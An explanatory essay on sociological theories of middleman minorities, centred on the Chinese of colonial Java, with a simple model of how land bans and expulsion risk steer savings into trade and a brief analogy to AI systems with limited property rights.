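# Middleman minorities: how limits on land and office push groups into commerce, and what this implies for AI systems with restricted property rights

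## What is a middleman minority?

A middleman minority is an ethnic or religious minority whose members cluster in intermediary occupations such as trade, moneylending, tax collection and brokerage. The sociologist Hubert Blalock named the pattern in 1967. Common examples include Jews in Europe, the Chinese in Southeast Asia and Indians in East Africa. Laws barred many of these groups from owning land, holding public office or joining a guild. One long-standing explanation is that these laws pushed them into commerce, but scholars still disagree about what causes the pattern.

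The Chinese of colonial Java are a well-documented middleman minority. Chinese merchants had lived in Java's ports for centuries before the Dutch East India Company founded Batavia, now Jakarta, in 1619. Claver (2014), in *Dutch Commerce and Chinese Merchants in Java*, describes how the Dutch assigned the Chinese in each town a separate quarter and governed them through Chinese officers, who had authority only over their own community. The Chinese had no political power outside it. By the late nineteenth century, a trader needed a travel pass to work in the countryside, and officials in many districts refused one to traders who owed taxes or were merely suspected of an offence. In the town of Kudus, every Chinese resident had to carry a light after dark unless he paid a guilder a month towards the street lamps.

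Land was also largely closed to the Chinese. The South China Morning Post reports that under the Agrarian Law of 1870, Europeans and "foreign Orientals" (Chinese, Indians and Arabs) could lease certain land but not buy it. The *Directory and Chronicle* (1901), a commercial handbook, explains that as a general rule nobody could sell land to foreigners, "not even to Dutchmen", because the law protected the Javanese in their possession of it.

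The Chinese instead traded, lent money and collected taxes. The most lucrative business was the revenue farm, the right to collect a particular tax or run a particular monopoly in one area for a fixed period. The government auctioned each farm to the highest bidder, who paid the state an agreed sum and kept whatever he raised above it. Chinese bidders ran farms for opium, salt, markets, slaughterhouses, pawnshops, ferries and tollgates. In 1890, by Claver's figures, 6,876 Chinese worked in tax farming across the colony, more than the 6,087 Dutch civil servants, and from 1826 to 1895 the farms brought in about 22% of state revenue. The Dutch had a political reason for the arrangement, since Javanese aristocrats might have used the money against them, while Chinese farmers seemed unlikely to spend it on political schemes.

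The position was profitable but never safe. In 1740, a massacre in Batavia killed thousands of Chinese after a revolt in the surrounding countryside. The Dutch were soon coaxing the survivors back to trade because the city could not supply itself without them. A slower reversal came at the end of the nineteenth century, when Dutch newspapers and politicians blamed Chinese opium farmers and moneylenders for the poverty of the Javanese. By 1904 the government had replaced the opium farms with its own monopoly, which earned more. How much the farmers lost is debatable. Their licences ran for fixed terms, an agricultural depression had already ruined most of the opium farms by 1889, and the state eventually wrote off most of the nearly six million guilders they owed.

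The land ban does not by itself explain why the Chinese in Java specialised in commerce. Chinese businessmen ran Batavia's first revenue farms in 1620, two and a half centuries before the Agrarian Law, and in 1892 the Chinese held 45% of the land in Java that private persons could legally own. The restrictions and the commercial specialisation coexisted for a long time, but that does not show which caused the other.

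### The three usual marks

Most ethnic minorities that face discrimination end up near the bottom of the economic order, but middleman minorities occupy a place in the middle, between producer and consumer, landlord and tenant, or ruler and subject. The standard account, *A Theory of Middleman Minorities* (Bonacich, 1973), lists the Jews of Europe, the Chinese of Southeast Asia, the Indians of East Africa, the Armenians of Turkey, the Parsis of India, the Syrians of West Africa, and the Greeks and Japanese of the United States. Later writers have used this list as a starting point and added Koreans who kept shops in Black neighbourhoods of American cities.

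The first mark of a middleman minority is occupational concentration. Bonacich reports that 63.6% of the Chinese in Jamaica worked in trade in 1943, compared with 2.2% of the whole population. In Germany in 1925, the share was 49.3% among Jews and 9.8% among everyone else. A group can be concentrated in trade without dominating it. The Chinese in Jamaica were under 1% of male wage earners and 22% of the people in trade. In Stamford, Connecticut, where Jews made up about 5% of the population in 1938, they owned 13 of the 15 jewellery shops but only 23 of the 188 retail groceries. Bonacich sets no threshold at which a group counts as a middleman minority, and it is probably better to treat the category as a matter of degree.

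The second mark is solidarity within the group. Members lend to one another on easy terms, hire relatives, share information and pool savings in rotating credit associations, where everyone pays into a common pot and members take turns receiving all of it. Many groups also keep their own schools and resist marrying outsiders. They can still be divided. In Java, the locally born Chinese and the newcomers from China mostly despised each other, and Claver notes that in 1889 poor newcomers in Yogyakarta pillaged the house of the Chinese captain who had tried to keep them out of business there.

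The third mark is hostility from the host society, meaning the majority population and the state. It has ranged from complaints about prices to boycotts, riots, expulsion and genocide. The best-known expulsion of recent times took place in Uganda. About 80,000 Asians lived there when President Idi Amin ordered them out in 1972, and almost all of them lost their homes and businesses, according to the journalist Peters.

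It is safer to define a middleman minority by its occupation alone. If the definition also required hostility, it would exclude trading minorities that weren't resented, and we couldn't use the remaining cases to test whether commerce causes resentment. Solidarity and hostility often accompany the occupation, but how closely they do has to be measured.

Douglas and Saenz, in the encyclopedia article *Middleman Minorities*, use a narrower definition that covers only minority entrepreneurs who mediate between a dominant and a subordinate group, and whose customers typically belong to a marginalised population. This includes Korean shopkeepers in Black districts of Los Angeles but not Cuban shopkeepers in Cuban districts of Miami, because the Cubans serve their own people and live among them. Sociologists call that an ethnic enclave. The Chinese of Java fit both the broader and the narrower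 definition. The broader one is more useful for a question about property, because a restriction on what a group may own applies to its members whoever their customers are.

### Kinds of restriction

"Kept out of land and office" covers several kinds of rules. A bar on landownership denies a group the main store of wealth in a farming society, and often the social rank that goes with it. A bar on public office leaves the group's property alone but makes it harder to defend, because members have no part in making the law or judging disputes under it. Guild rules restricted occupations. In much of medieval and early modern Europe, a craftsman had to belong to a guild to practise his trade, and many Christian guilds admitted no Jews. Rules on residence and movement, like the quarters and passes of Java, limit where people may live and which customers they can reach.

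A state can impose one of these restrictions without the others, and can do so after a group has already succeeded in commerce. California passed a law against Japanese landownership in 1913 and later tightened it. By then Japanese growers were already competing with white farmers. Bonacich shows that the official report supporting the tougher law included the complaint that Americans could not match the growers' long hours and family labour.

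Each restriction can also be either an asset ban, which forbids a group to hold a kind of property, or an asset cap, which sets a maximum holding. If a family wants to put 600 guilders of its savings into land, a ban diverts all 600 to other uses. A cap of 500 guilders' worth of land diverts only 100, and it doesn't affect a poorer family that wants 300 guilders' worth. Caps therefore constrain the richer members of a group, while bans constrain everyone who would have bought.

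In practice, bans on owning land are often partial. The colonial rule in Java forbade foreigners to own most land but allowed them to lease some of it. Authorities in the Indonesian region of Yogyakarta revived a version of this rule in 1975, and it is still in force. The South China Morning Post reports that Chinese Indonesians there cannot hold freehold title but can take leases that typically last 30 years. A tenant on such terms can farm or build, but he cannot pass the land on permanently, and he depends on someone else to renew the lease when it runs out.

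A group can get around either a ban or a cap by using a nominee, a person who holds property in his or her own name for someone else's benefit. Something similar happened when governments in Southeast Asia reserved import and export permits for indigenous businessmen. Many of the new permit holders lacked capital and contacts and, according to an account Bonacich quotes, sold their permits to the Chinese traders the policy was meant to displace.

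### Four properties of assets

Whatever a restricted group holds instead of land, four properties of the substitute matter for what happens to the group afterwards.

An asset is liquid if its owner can sell it quickly at close to its full price, and portable if the owner can take it along when leaving. Bonacich largely treats the two as the same. She argues that liquidity is the common feature of middleman occupations, and she counts barbers, tailors and doctors among them as well as traders. But a barber's skill is portable rather than liquid, because he can take it across a border but can only hire it out, not sell it. A merchant can sell a warehouse of cloth within weeks, so it is liquid, but he has to abandon it if he must leave at short notice.

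An asset's visibility to the state is how easily officials can find and value it. Fields are highly visible because they stay in place and a tax collector can count their crops. Money is much less visible. The economist Bert Hoselitz, quoted by Bonacich, observed that a moneylender deals in a commodity that he can easily transport or hide. But some commercial wealth is easy to see. A revenue farm was about as visible as an asset can be, because the government had issued the licence and knew exactly what the licence holder had bid for it.

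The fourth property is dependence on other people's promises. A loan, unlike a gold coin, is worth only what the borrower will repay. Java's retail trade ran on credit at almost every level. As Claver reconstructs it from a Dutch inquiry of the 1890s, Chinese wholesalers normally supplied Chinese retailers on credit without collateral or even a written note. Those retailers supplied smaller traders with goods worth 30 or 40 guilders for up to three months, at 20 to 25% interest, and the smaller traders supplied pedlars for a week or two at 30 to 50%. A family in this chain could be well off on paper while most of its wealth was money that others owed it.

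The table compares five common assets under ordinary conditions. A war or a change in the law can alter any of the entries.

| Asset | Liquidity | Portability | Visibility to the state | Dependence on promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Low; sales are slow, and the law may limit who can buy | None | High | Low, so long as the state honours the title |
| Shop stock | Fairly high, at a discount in a hurry | Low; goods are bulky | High; goods sit on open shelves | Low, unless the shop sells on credit |
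| Loan | Varies; a buyer must trust the borrower | Good only if the lender can collect from afar | Low, unless someone registers it | Complete |
| Coin | Full | High | Low | Very low |
| Skill | None; the owner can only hire it out | Complete | The work is visible, but officials cannot take the skill | Moderate; it needs customers and permission to practise |

No asset in the table is best on every count. Coin comes closest, but it earns nothing while it is stored. A merchant who wants a return has to turn it into goods or loans, which makes his wealth easier to see or dependent on someone else's good faith. Channeling, the movement of a restricted group's wealth and effort into the assets and occupations left open to it, therefore does not lead to one predictable kind of vulnerability. A community of goldsmiths and a community of village lenders may both have entered commerce because they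 could not buy land, but a hostile government would have to use quite different methods to seize their wealth.

### Why the question now extends to AI

AI systems currently own nothing; the money an AI agent spends belongs to a person or a company. Some legal scholars propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, within limits. If those limits let an AI system hold money and contracts, but not land or the chips and data centres it runs on, its assets would be rather like those of a merchant in Batavia. The comparison is loose, because a merchant had a family and a body to protect and could leave by ship, while a software agent might copy itself and might have no use for wealth beyond its task. Research on middleman minorities is about people, so any conclusions about AI drawn from it are inferences by analogy.

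The outcomes to test, for both human groups and AI systems, are power, resentment and exposure to expropriation. Power here means using a commercial position to win terms from rulers, customers and competitors that a group could not otherwise get. Resentment ranges from grumbling about interest rates to organised violence. Expropriation is the taking of property without adequate compensation, whether by outright seizure, cancelled debts, special taxes or withdrawn licences. These outcomes can work against each other. In 1890s Java, the Dutch press called for action against Chinese commerce while government investigators conceded that the colony's trade could not run without it.

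## How do sociologists explain the move into trade?

The most familiar explanation is that minorities go into business because rulers close other careers to them. Other writers point to a group's late arrival, a gap in the host society that somebody had to fill, or the migrants' plans to go home. Which explanation is right matters for property law. If closed careers are the cause, opening them should draw people out of trade, but if migrants choose trade because they expect to leave, opening the land market may change very little.

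### Weber on exclusion and insecurity

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, the German sociologist Weber (1905) argued briefly that minorities ruled by another group have an unusually strong tendency to go into business because they have little political influence. In his account, gifted members who cannot rise in state service seek recognition in commerce instead. His examples were the Poles in Russia and eastern Prussia, the Huguenots (French Protestants) under Louis XIV, the Nonconformists and Quakers in England, and the Jews over two thousand years.

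The Poles are the most useful of these examples because they had more political power in some regions than in others. Weber thought they were advancing faster economically under Russian and Prussian rule than in Galicia, the Austrian province where they had the upper hand. But he gave no figures, and the regions differed in many ways besides who governed them.

Weber mentioned the pattern mainly because he had found an exception to it. Catholics in Germany had not turned to business in this way, and neither had Catholics in Holland and England when the authorities persecuted or barely tolerated them. Protestants, however, took to business both as rulers and as subjects. Exclusion was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to make a group commercial, and Weber concluded that the difference between Protestants and Catholics came mainly from their religious beliefs. His remark also concerns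 public office rather than land, and business in general, including factories, so it only partly supports the idea that land bans create traders and moneylenders.

Weber also linked the move into trade to insecurity. In *Class, Status, Party*, he used the term "pariah peoples" for dispersed communities that have their own occupational traditions, keep contact with their neighbours to a minimum and live in a precarious legal position. The host society tolerates them, and often grants them privileges, because it cannot do without their work. In a passage that Bonacich quotes from Weber's sociology of religion, he added that the precarious position of the Jews made it hard for them to run industrial enterprises with fixed capital, which left them trade, and above all dealing in money.

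A mill might take ten years to repay its cost, and a consignment of cloth three months. A merchant who fears that the next ruler will expel him can risk money on the cloth but not the mill, even if the law allows him to own both. Fear of expulsion can therefore lead a minority into the same occupations as a ban on landownership, but the two problems call for different remedies. If a government repealed the ban but kept the power to expel the minority, very few of its members might buy farms.

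Weber also thought that pariah peoples kept a double moral standard, which allowed them to do things with strangers that they forbade among themselves, such as lending at interest. This may help explain why outsiders could do business that insiders could not, but it applies to any close-knit group and doesn't explain why only some became lenders.

Scholars have also criticised Weber's concept of a "pariah people". Cahnman (1974) argues in *Pariahs, Strangers and Court-Jews* that Weber never made clear that it was an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model to compare with real cases, and never showed that it fitted the history. The word "pariah" has also become an insult. Sica (2014) suggests in *When Great Scholars Disagree* that many later scholars would not have objected if Weber had written *Gastvolk*, "guest people", throughout. Changing the label would not affect the argument about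 insecurity. The historical objection is more serious, because "precarious" covers everything from a revocable charter to an annual threat of massacre.

### Simmel's stranger and Léon's people-class

In *The Stranger*, first published in German in 1908, Simmel (1950) started from the order in which people arrive. A self-sufficient group needs a trader only for goods from outside, and the person who brings them is usually an outsider. Simmel was more interested in the trader who stays, the man who "comes today and stays tomorrow".

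By the time a newcomer settles, others already hold the land and practice the crafts. To farm, he must persuade somebody to sell him a field. If the village has one blacksmith with just enough customers to live on, opening a second forge will probably ruin both smiths. But he can bring in cloth from the next town without taking anyone's place. Simmel argued that trade can always absorb more people than farming or craft production, because a trader can keep finding new goods and new combinations of buyers and sellers. He called the history of European Jews the classical example.

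Simmel wrote that the stranger is no "owner of soil", meaning both actual land and any fixed place in the life of the group. Arriving late could put someone in this position without any law, though a land ban would make the position more rigid. Simmel also thought the stranger was mobile because he was restricted to trade and finance. Bonacich later argued the reverse, that people choose trade because they intend to move on.

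Simmel thought distance gave the stranger an advantage he called objectivity. Some Italian cities hired their judges from elsewhere because every local candidate had family or party interests. A trader with no relatives in town can likewise refuse credit to a bad customer without starting a family quarrel. But people who treat someone as a stranger tend to see a type instead of an individual. Simmel noted that in medieval Frankfurt a Christian's tax rose and fell with his fortune, while each Jew paid a fixed amount.

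These examples illustrate the idea but do not test it, and Simmel did not ask why many newcomers become labourers instead of shopkeepers. Škorić, Kišjuhas and Škorić (2013) observe that Simmel's stranger became very influential in sociology, but that those who used the concept did not always understand it properly.

Abraham Léon, a Belgian Marxist who died in Auschwitz in 1944, saw the economic role as primary. He called the Jews a "people-class", a people who were also an economic class. He argued that they had survived as a distinct people because precapitalist societies needed a separate commercial class, and that Jews who left that class tended to lose their religion and language within a few generations. The anthropologist Zenner, in *American Jewry in the Light of Middleman Minority Theories*, treats "people-class" as Léon's equivalent of "middleman minority" and notes that he expected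 advanced capitalism to encourage Jews to assimilate.

The American evidence supports Léon only in part. Zenner describes large numbers of American Jews leaving family business for universities, government and the management of big corporations, work that had little in common with the old middleman role. Many assimilated to some degree, as Léon would have expected. Yet Zenner found them socially distant from other Americans and thought Simmel's stranger described them well. This suggests that a group can remain distinct after leaving its economic niche, at least for a few generations.

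### Between rulers and ruled

Blalock, who named the pattern, focused on such minorities' position relative to power. In the societies he called "peasant-feudal", a small elite ruled a large peasantry, and a minority with no share in government carried on business between them. The minority depended on the elite for protection but dealt with the peasantry face to face. In bad times, the elite could let the minority take the blame.

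Irwin Rinder had described the same social structure in the late 1950s as a "status gap", a division so wide that neither side would do the work that connected them. An aristocrat, for example, would lose standing by haggling with peasants. In Bonacich's summary of this literature, outsiders were suited to this work for several reasons. They had no place in the local ranking, so they could deal with anyone. They had no relatives among their customers to make claims that might ruin the business. They also collected the rents and debts in person, so popular anger fell on them before it reached the landlord.

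*Minorías intermediarias y la consolidación de la sociología de la empresarialidad étnica* (Riesco-Sanz, 2020) describes the argument that traditional societies despised profit-seeking and left it to people outside their moral community. On this account, the elite could tolerate a rich foreigner more easily than a rich native because it could expel the foreigner. The Dutch preference for Chinese revenue farmers over Javanese aristocrats is similar. *The Immigrant Enclave*, by Portes and Manning, describes the relationship as an exchange. The elite gets commercial services in poor districts and a buffer against discontent, and the middlemen accept the danger in return for a share of the profits from taxes, retail prices and usury.

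The status gap can explain a ban on landownership as well as the commercial role. An elite that wants its middlemen rich but politically harmless has good reason to keep them from owning land, where they might acquire tenants and a local following. The ban would then help maintain an arrangement that existed for other reasons. This is an inference from the theory, and confirming it would require evidence of what particular rulers intended.

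Bonacich had two main objections. Middleman minorities persisted after colonial elites had left and in industrial countries where no such gap existed. And the same groups, such as the Chinese and the Indians, became middlemen in one country after another, so the receiving society could not be the whole explanation. She also disagreed with Blalock, who had counted people of mixed ancestry, such as the Eurasians of Indonesia, as middleman minorities. They had kin on both sides, which removed the supposed advantage of foreignness, and she saw little evidence that they had specialised in trade.

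Her objections show more convincingly that the theory is incomplete than that it is wrong. Zenner agrees that the United States had no wide status gap, but says smaller openings appeared and closed there all the time. Jewish immigrants took over shops in slums that established merchants thought beneath them, and Korean and Iraqi Chaldean immigrants later took over many of those shops. In southern Africa, Jews followed Scots into trade and Indians followed the Jews. If different groups keep filling the same position, something about the host economy must be creating it. The status gap explains why a society has room for middlemen, but another theory is needed to explain which groups take that role.

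### Bonacich's model, step by step

Bonacich began with migrants' intentions. She claimed that every middleman group she had examined started out as sojourners, people who did not plan to settle permanently. Sojourners have a reason to be thrifty and will put up with long hours and few comforts for some years, because they expect to enjoy their money elsewhere. They also have a reason to avoid any business that would tie up their savings when they want to leave.

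The Chinese in Southeast Asia illustrate the effect. According to an account that Bonacich quotes, the typical emigrant hoped to send home enough money for his family to buy land in their village in China, and to retire there. He therefore kept his assets in Southeast Asia as liquid as he could. Someone who looked only at his occupation in Southeast Asia could easily attribute his avoidance of farming to local law or to a commercial culture.

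Sojourning also holds a group together. Someone who expects to go home has reason to keep up ties with people from his own district, whom he will meet again, and less reason to befriend the host population. These ties lower business costs by making both loans and labor easier to get cheaply. An employee accepts poor pay because his employer will later help him open a shop. In San Francisco in 1909, Japanese laundries paid workers $28.90 a month, plus board worth about $8 to $10, for a 60- to 72-hour week. White-owned laundries paid $69.74 a month for a 49-hour week. Counting board, Japanese owners paid roughly 40% as much for an hour's work as white owners did.

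The savings can extend along a chain of firms. Jewish clothing manufacturers in New York sold to Jewish wholesalers, who supplied Jewish shops, and credit was easier to get at each stage because the parties knew one another. Some groups also restrained competition among their own members through guilds, of which Armenians in eighteenth-century Constantinople had 72. Low costs, liquid occupations and mutual help together lead these groups to concentrate in a few trades, which Bonacich regarded as their hallmark. She cites one estimate that 97% of the Chinese in Mississippi ran grocery stores.

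#### Clients, competitors and workers

Commercial success then brings the group into conflict with three sections of the host society, including its clients, who want lower prices and rents than the middleman does. Before the 1949 riots in Durban, South Africa, many Africans rented small plots, mostly from Indian landlords, built shacks on them and bought their food from Indian shopkeepers while prices were rising. Bonacich argued against the view that the Indians were scapegoats for the white government, noting that Thais made similar complaints about Chinese merchants although Thailand had no dominant white group. The Durban example raises a problem for her theory, though, because land on the edge of a city is hardly a liquid asset.

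Minority traders' low costs draw resentment from competitors, both established firms that lose customers and would-be shopkeepers who cannot break into the trade. Chinese groceries had spread across Jamaica by 1911, and the public could see former labourers displacing native shopkeepers. After independence, governments in Southeast Asia and East Africa often sided with local competitors and imposed special taxes or limits on licences.

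The conflict with labour arises because employees in a family firm hardly think of themselves as workers. In 1937 a grocery clerks' union in Los Angeles tried to recruit the staff of Japanese-owned shops. White employers could not raise wages much while their Japanese competitors paid less, so the union needed to organise clerks in both groups of shops. The Japanese clerks refused to join, and organised labour blacklisted and picketed the shops.

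Group solidarity causes a further kind of hostility, which all three sections can share. They accuse the minority of clannishness, loyalty to another country and draining wealth abroad through remittances. Bonacich compares such groups with the Amish, a Christian community in the United States that is just as separate but largely self-sufficient, and does not arouse the same concern. The comparison suggests that people object to separateness mainly when the separate group has economic power over them.

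Bonacich saw even extreme measures, such as expulsion, as the outcome of real conflicts of interest, though she said she meant to explain them, not justify them. She argued that governments tried mild measures first and turned to harsher ones when the minority used its organisation and money to defeat them. This seems unlikely to explain the scale of some persecutions, and she doesn't compare cases where the conflict was equally sharp but the outcome was peaceful. Sheldon Stryker objected that suspicions of disloyalty become dangerous mainly where a nation-state is being built or a central government is weak. Bonacich replied, in an exchange that Riesco-Sanz reports, that the economic conflicts exist everywhere, but each side's power and ability to organise vary. The two positions are compatible if commerce causes the grievance and political conditions determine how people act on it.

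#### Where the law comes in

Bonacich argues that hostility turns a group's voluntary separation into forced separation and strengthens its attachment to the homeland, partly because members may need somewhere to flee. She describes restrictive laws, such as California's land law and limits on licences, as responses to a minority's success in business. But she also argues that when host governments try to weaken a minority with measures such as bans on owning land, the bans leave its members with fewer alternatives and concentrate them further in the trades they already practise. Portes and Manning similarly say that California's land laws accelerated a Japanese move into urban business.

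Suppose 60 of a community's 100 families keep shops, 20 farm and 20 do other work. The state then bans the group from owning or leasing farmland, and all 20 farming families open shops. The ban accounts for only 20 of the 80 families now keeping shops, though a later visitor may well conclude that it accounts for all of them. The other 60 kept shops before the ban, and their success may have prompted it.

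In the earlier steps of Bonacich's model, legal restriction is not what makes migrants thrifty, gives them a taste for liquid assets or binds them to one another. She rejects the view that discrimination was the original cause, because discrimination usually pushes a minority to the bottom of society and damages its solidarity. A theory based on exclusion would have to explain why a few groups responded by getting rich instead. She quotes Weber on how a precarious legal position rules out fixed investment, but gives that argument no separate place in her model. This is a significant gap, since fear of expulsion could make people prefer liquid assets even if they have no wish to leave.

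The remaining steps explain why the position lasts. Some sojourners cannot go home because a foreign power has conquered their country. Others do so well in business that they would be poorer if they returned. Both groups stay but hold on to the idea of returning, and become something like Simmel's strangers. Those who give up that idea, mix with their neighbours and take jobs outside the group eventually stop being middlemen.

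### Later syntheses

By the end of the 1970s it was fairly clear that no single cause explained every case. In 1980 Jonathan Turner and Bonacich combined the earlier arguments in *Toward a Composite Theory of Middleman Minorities*. They argued that conditions in the host society, such as discrimination and a status gap, combine with features of the migrants, such as sojourning and habits of mutual help, to produce occupational concentration, solidarity and hostility, each of which then strengthens the others. The composite theory is more realistic than its parts but harder to refute, because when one cause is missing from a case, another can usually be found.

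In *The Jewish Century* (2004), the historian Yuri Slezkine divided traditional societies into "Apollonians", who produce food or rule over those who do, and "Mercurians", who live among them and provide services. The second group, named after the Roman god of merchants and messengers, includes Roma as well as Jews, Armenians and overseas Chinese. He argued that the Mercurians' separate languages, food rules and marriage customs help qualify them for the work by keeping them apart from their customers. His account describes complementarity well, in which two groups supply different services and each gains from the other's presence, but it explains less about how a particular law changes what people do.

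### Objections and replies

The sojourner model cannot be a general explanation, because many middlemen were settlers. Jews are one of the best-known middleman groups, but Zenner points out that Jewish immigrants to North America came to stay and returned home less often than Italians or Puerto Ricans, whom few scholars call middlemen. The model does fit some other traders. Muslims from the island of Djerba ran grocery shops on the Tunisian mainland for much of their adult lives, but they left their wives on the island and returned there to retire.

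Some critics think sojourning instead discourages migrants from starting businesses. Riesco-Sanz summarises work by Alejandro Portes and by Howard Aldrich and Roger Waldinger, who argue that temporary migrants tend to accept any wage job because their long-term plans, including any for a business, are at home. A migrant who plans to leave in three years can earn wages from his first day, while a new shop may take all three years to pay for itself. On this view, political exiles have more reason to open a shop because they cannot go back. Russian Jews in New York are an example. Portes and Manning describe them as mostly permanent migrants fleeing persecution, many of whom went straight into street peddling.

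Bonacich had anticipated part of this. She called sojourning necessary but not sufficient, and acknowledged that many sojourners remained labourers. For Jews, Armenians and Parsis, she relied on their attachment to an ancestral homeland. Riesco-Sanz notes that she later gave sojourning less weight without abandoning it. But if devotion to a country that one's ancestors left centuries ago counts as sojourning, nearly all religious minorities would qualify. The economic argument also weakens, because a family with no plan to leave has no need to be ready to sell up unless it fears being forced out. Weber's explanation was this fear of expulsion, and it fits the settled groups better.

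The category also covers such different cases that Zenner found it hard to write a definition that fitted every group on the usual lists. He settled on groups with a disproportionate share of their adult men in trade, commerce and banking, and expected that share to exceed half in communities of fewer than 5,000 people. Other writers add tailors, doctors and vegetable growers. Bonacich had used the Jews of Manhattan and the Japanese of the West Coast as evidence for her theory, but Portes and Manning classify both groups as immigrant enclaves rather than middlemen, because they built networks of producers, suppliers and lenders that sold into the general economy.

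She and John Modell argued in 1980 that middleman minorities share a way of organising work. Riesco-Sanz explains that the defining feature is self-employment, or employment by self-employed members of the same group, whatever the line of business. This accounts for the tailors and vegetable growers, but it drops the connection with brokerage and liquid assets. A vineyard and a pawnshop can both be family firms, but a hostile government could seize the vineyard much more easily.

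It is also unclear whether solidarity came before the niche or grew out of it. People who work in the same trade meet every day, and their social lives may shrink to colleagues and relatives. Credit within the group depends on reputation, so a shopkeeper who wants a loan has reason to attend the temple and join the merchants' association. Zenner found that few professionals working for New York State had family contacts when they first got their jobs, and he expected family-based employment to decline as Jews moved into large organisations. If ties weaken once people no longer need them for business, business was probably sustaining some of them.

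By 1980, Bonacich and Modell described solidarity, hostility and small business as a loop in which each supports the others, and they argued that ethnic groups tend to dissolve when their members stop sharing economic interests. But any of the three could have started the loop. Showing that solidarity came first would require evidence that members lent to and hired one another before they specialised in trade, or a comparison with equally close-knit migrants who took factory jobs. Bonacich's examples cannot settle the question, since she chose groups that had already become middlemen.

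Riesco-Sanz adds that the decisive cause in her model still lies in the minority, despite the model's attention to the host society. The model covers thrift and trust at length, but gives much less attention to why certain trades remained open to small family firms. The same criticism applies to legal restrictions, which also need explaining.

### What each theory predicts

The theories differ in what they predict would happen if a government lifted its restrictions. Most of these writers did not address the question directly, so the predictions in the table are inferences from the mechanisms they proposed. The predictions assume that the law really changes and that officials don't replace the old restrictions with informal obstacles.

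| Theory | What keeps the group in trade | Likely effect of lifting the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Weber on political exclusion | Ambitious members have no career in the state | Opening public office draws talented people out of business; opening land alone does little |
| Weber on pariah peoples | Fixed investments are too risky | Little change until members trust that the state will not expel them or seize their property |
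| Simmel | Earlier residents already hold the land and the established crafts | Slow change, as land comes up for sale and members cease to be strangers |
| Léon | A precapitalist economy needs a separate commercial class | Little change while that need lasts; assimilation once it ends |
| Blalock and Rinder | Neither elite nor peasantry will do the connecting work | Little change while the status gap remains |
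| Bonacich | Plans to leave, low costs within the group and, later, hostile laws | A partial decline, mostly among people whom the law had forced into trade |
| Turner and Bonacich | Several causes that strengthen one another | A gradual decline, if hostility and discrimination also ease |
| Slezkine | Inherited service skills and a separate identity | A move into the professions and other skilled services, with little return to farming |

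## How does barring one asset change what a group holds?

Weber's argument about insecurity implies that fear of expulsion can move a minority's savings into trade, just as a ban on landownership can. A simple model with two assets shows when each cause matters. Its figures are only illustrative.

### Two assets and a chance of expulsion

Suppose land returns 6% a year and trade 5%, and each family puts its savings where it expects to earn more. If nobody expects trouble, a family with 1,000 guilders buys land and earns 60 guilders a year. A ban on landownership moves the money into trade, where it earns 50. The ban lowers the family's annual return by one percentage point and is the only reason the family is in trade.

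Now add a yearly chance of expulsion, *h*, measured in percentage points. A family that has to leave loses 90% of the value of its land, because it must sell at once or walk away. It loses only 30% of its commercial wealth, since it can ship some of its goods and collect some of its debts from abroad. The expected yearly returns, in per cent, are then:

- Land: 6 − 0.9*h*
- Trade: 5 − 0.3*h*

The two are equal when 0.6*h* = 1, so *h* is about 1.67%, or one expulsion every 60 years on average. If *h* is higher, the family chooses trade even if the law allows it to buy land.

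| Yearly chance of expulsion | Expected return on land | Expected return on trade | Choice without a ban | Yearly cost of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | Land | 1.0 point |
| 1% | 5.1% | 4.7% | Land | 0.4 points |
| 1.67% | 4.5% | 4.5% | Either | None |
| 3% | 3.3% | 4.1% | Trade | None |
| 5% | 1.5% | 3.5% | Trade | None |

A ban and insecurity can therefore produce the same holdings. In one hypothetical town, the minority is perfectly safe but cannot buy land, while in another it can buy land but faces a 3% chance of expulsion each year. Minority families in both towns keep all their wealth in trade, so a historian with only a list of their occupations could not tell the towns apart. If the first town repealed its ban, however, families there would start buying land. In a town with both a ban and a 3% risk, repeal would change nothing until the risk fell below 1.67%.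 Real cases often combine the two, since a ruler hostile enough to forbid a minority to own land may also be more likely to expel it.

The threshold is the gap between the two returns divided by the gap between the two losses, so it depends on how much commercial wealth families lose in an expulsion. If they lost 60% of it instead of 30%, the threshold would double to 3.33%. If the government also cancelled every debt owed to the people it expelled, and commercial losses reached 90%, no amount of danger would make trade the better choice. Insecurity can explain a move into trade only where commercial wealth is safer than land.

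The model also assumes that families care only about average returns. Most people would probably give up some income to avoid ruin, so they would start moving their savings out of land before the risk reached 1.67%, or divide them between the two assets.

### A cap on land

A fixed cap works differently, because its effect grows with the group's wealth. Suppose the law lets a minority hold land worth 20 in total, and land is still the better investment. A group worth 100 puts 20 into land and the remaining 80% of its wealth into other assets. When the group is worth 200, it still has 20 in land, so other assets make up 90% of its wealth. At 1,000, they make up 98%.

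Under a fixed cap on its total land, a group whose wealth grew from 100 to 200 would become more commercial, even though neither the law nor anyone's preferences had changed. A cap set at 20% of the group's wealth would instead keep the share of other assets at 80% however rich the group became. The effect of a limit per household depends on how the group's wealth grows. If it doubles because the number of households doubles, the shares stay the same, but if the existing households get richer, the share in land falls.

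The risk of expulsion can also make a cap on land irrelevant. At a 3% yearly chance of expulsion, the families in the model don't want any land, so raising the cap from 20 to 50 would not change what they hold.

### What the model leaves out

Returns in trade may fall as more people enter it. If a land ban pushes in enough families to lower the return from 5% to 4%, each displaced family loses two percentage points instead of one, and everyone who was already trading loses one. Crowding would also make families leave land gradually as the danger rose, instead of all at once. Simmel thought trade could absorb newcomers more easily than farming, and if he was right, the effect of crowding is fairly small.

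Nominees and leases weaken a ban. A nominee who charges half a point a year leaves the family with 5.5% from land, which is still better than trade. The land register then lists no minority owners even though the minority's money is in land, and the family risks the nominee keeping the field. Leasing lets people go on farming without owning. Fiji kept colonial laws that reserve all but 8% of its land for indigenous Fijians or the government, but many Fijians of Indian descent farm there as tenants. Tenants had obtained another 30 years on 102 of the 134 long leases that had expired by 2000, according to Chand and Clemens (2019), in *Human Capital Investment under Exit Options*. But the tenants had no property right in the land and only very weak rights to their improvements.

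Restrictions on the majority can have as much effect as restrictions on the minority. When the medieval Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, it removed some of the competition for lenders outside its authority. If lending pays 7% for this reason and land pays 6%, a minority will choose lending even if it is allowed to own land and faces no danger. The status gap that Rinder described reduces competition in a similar way.

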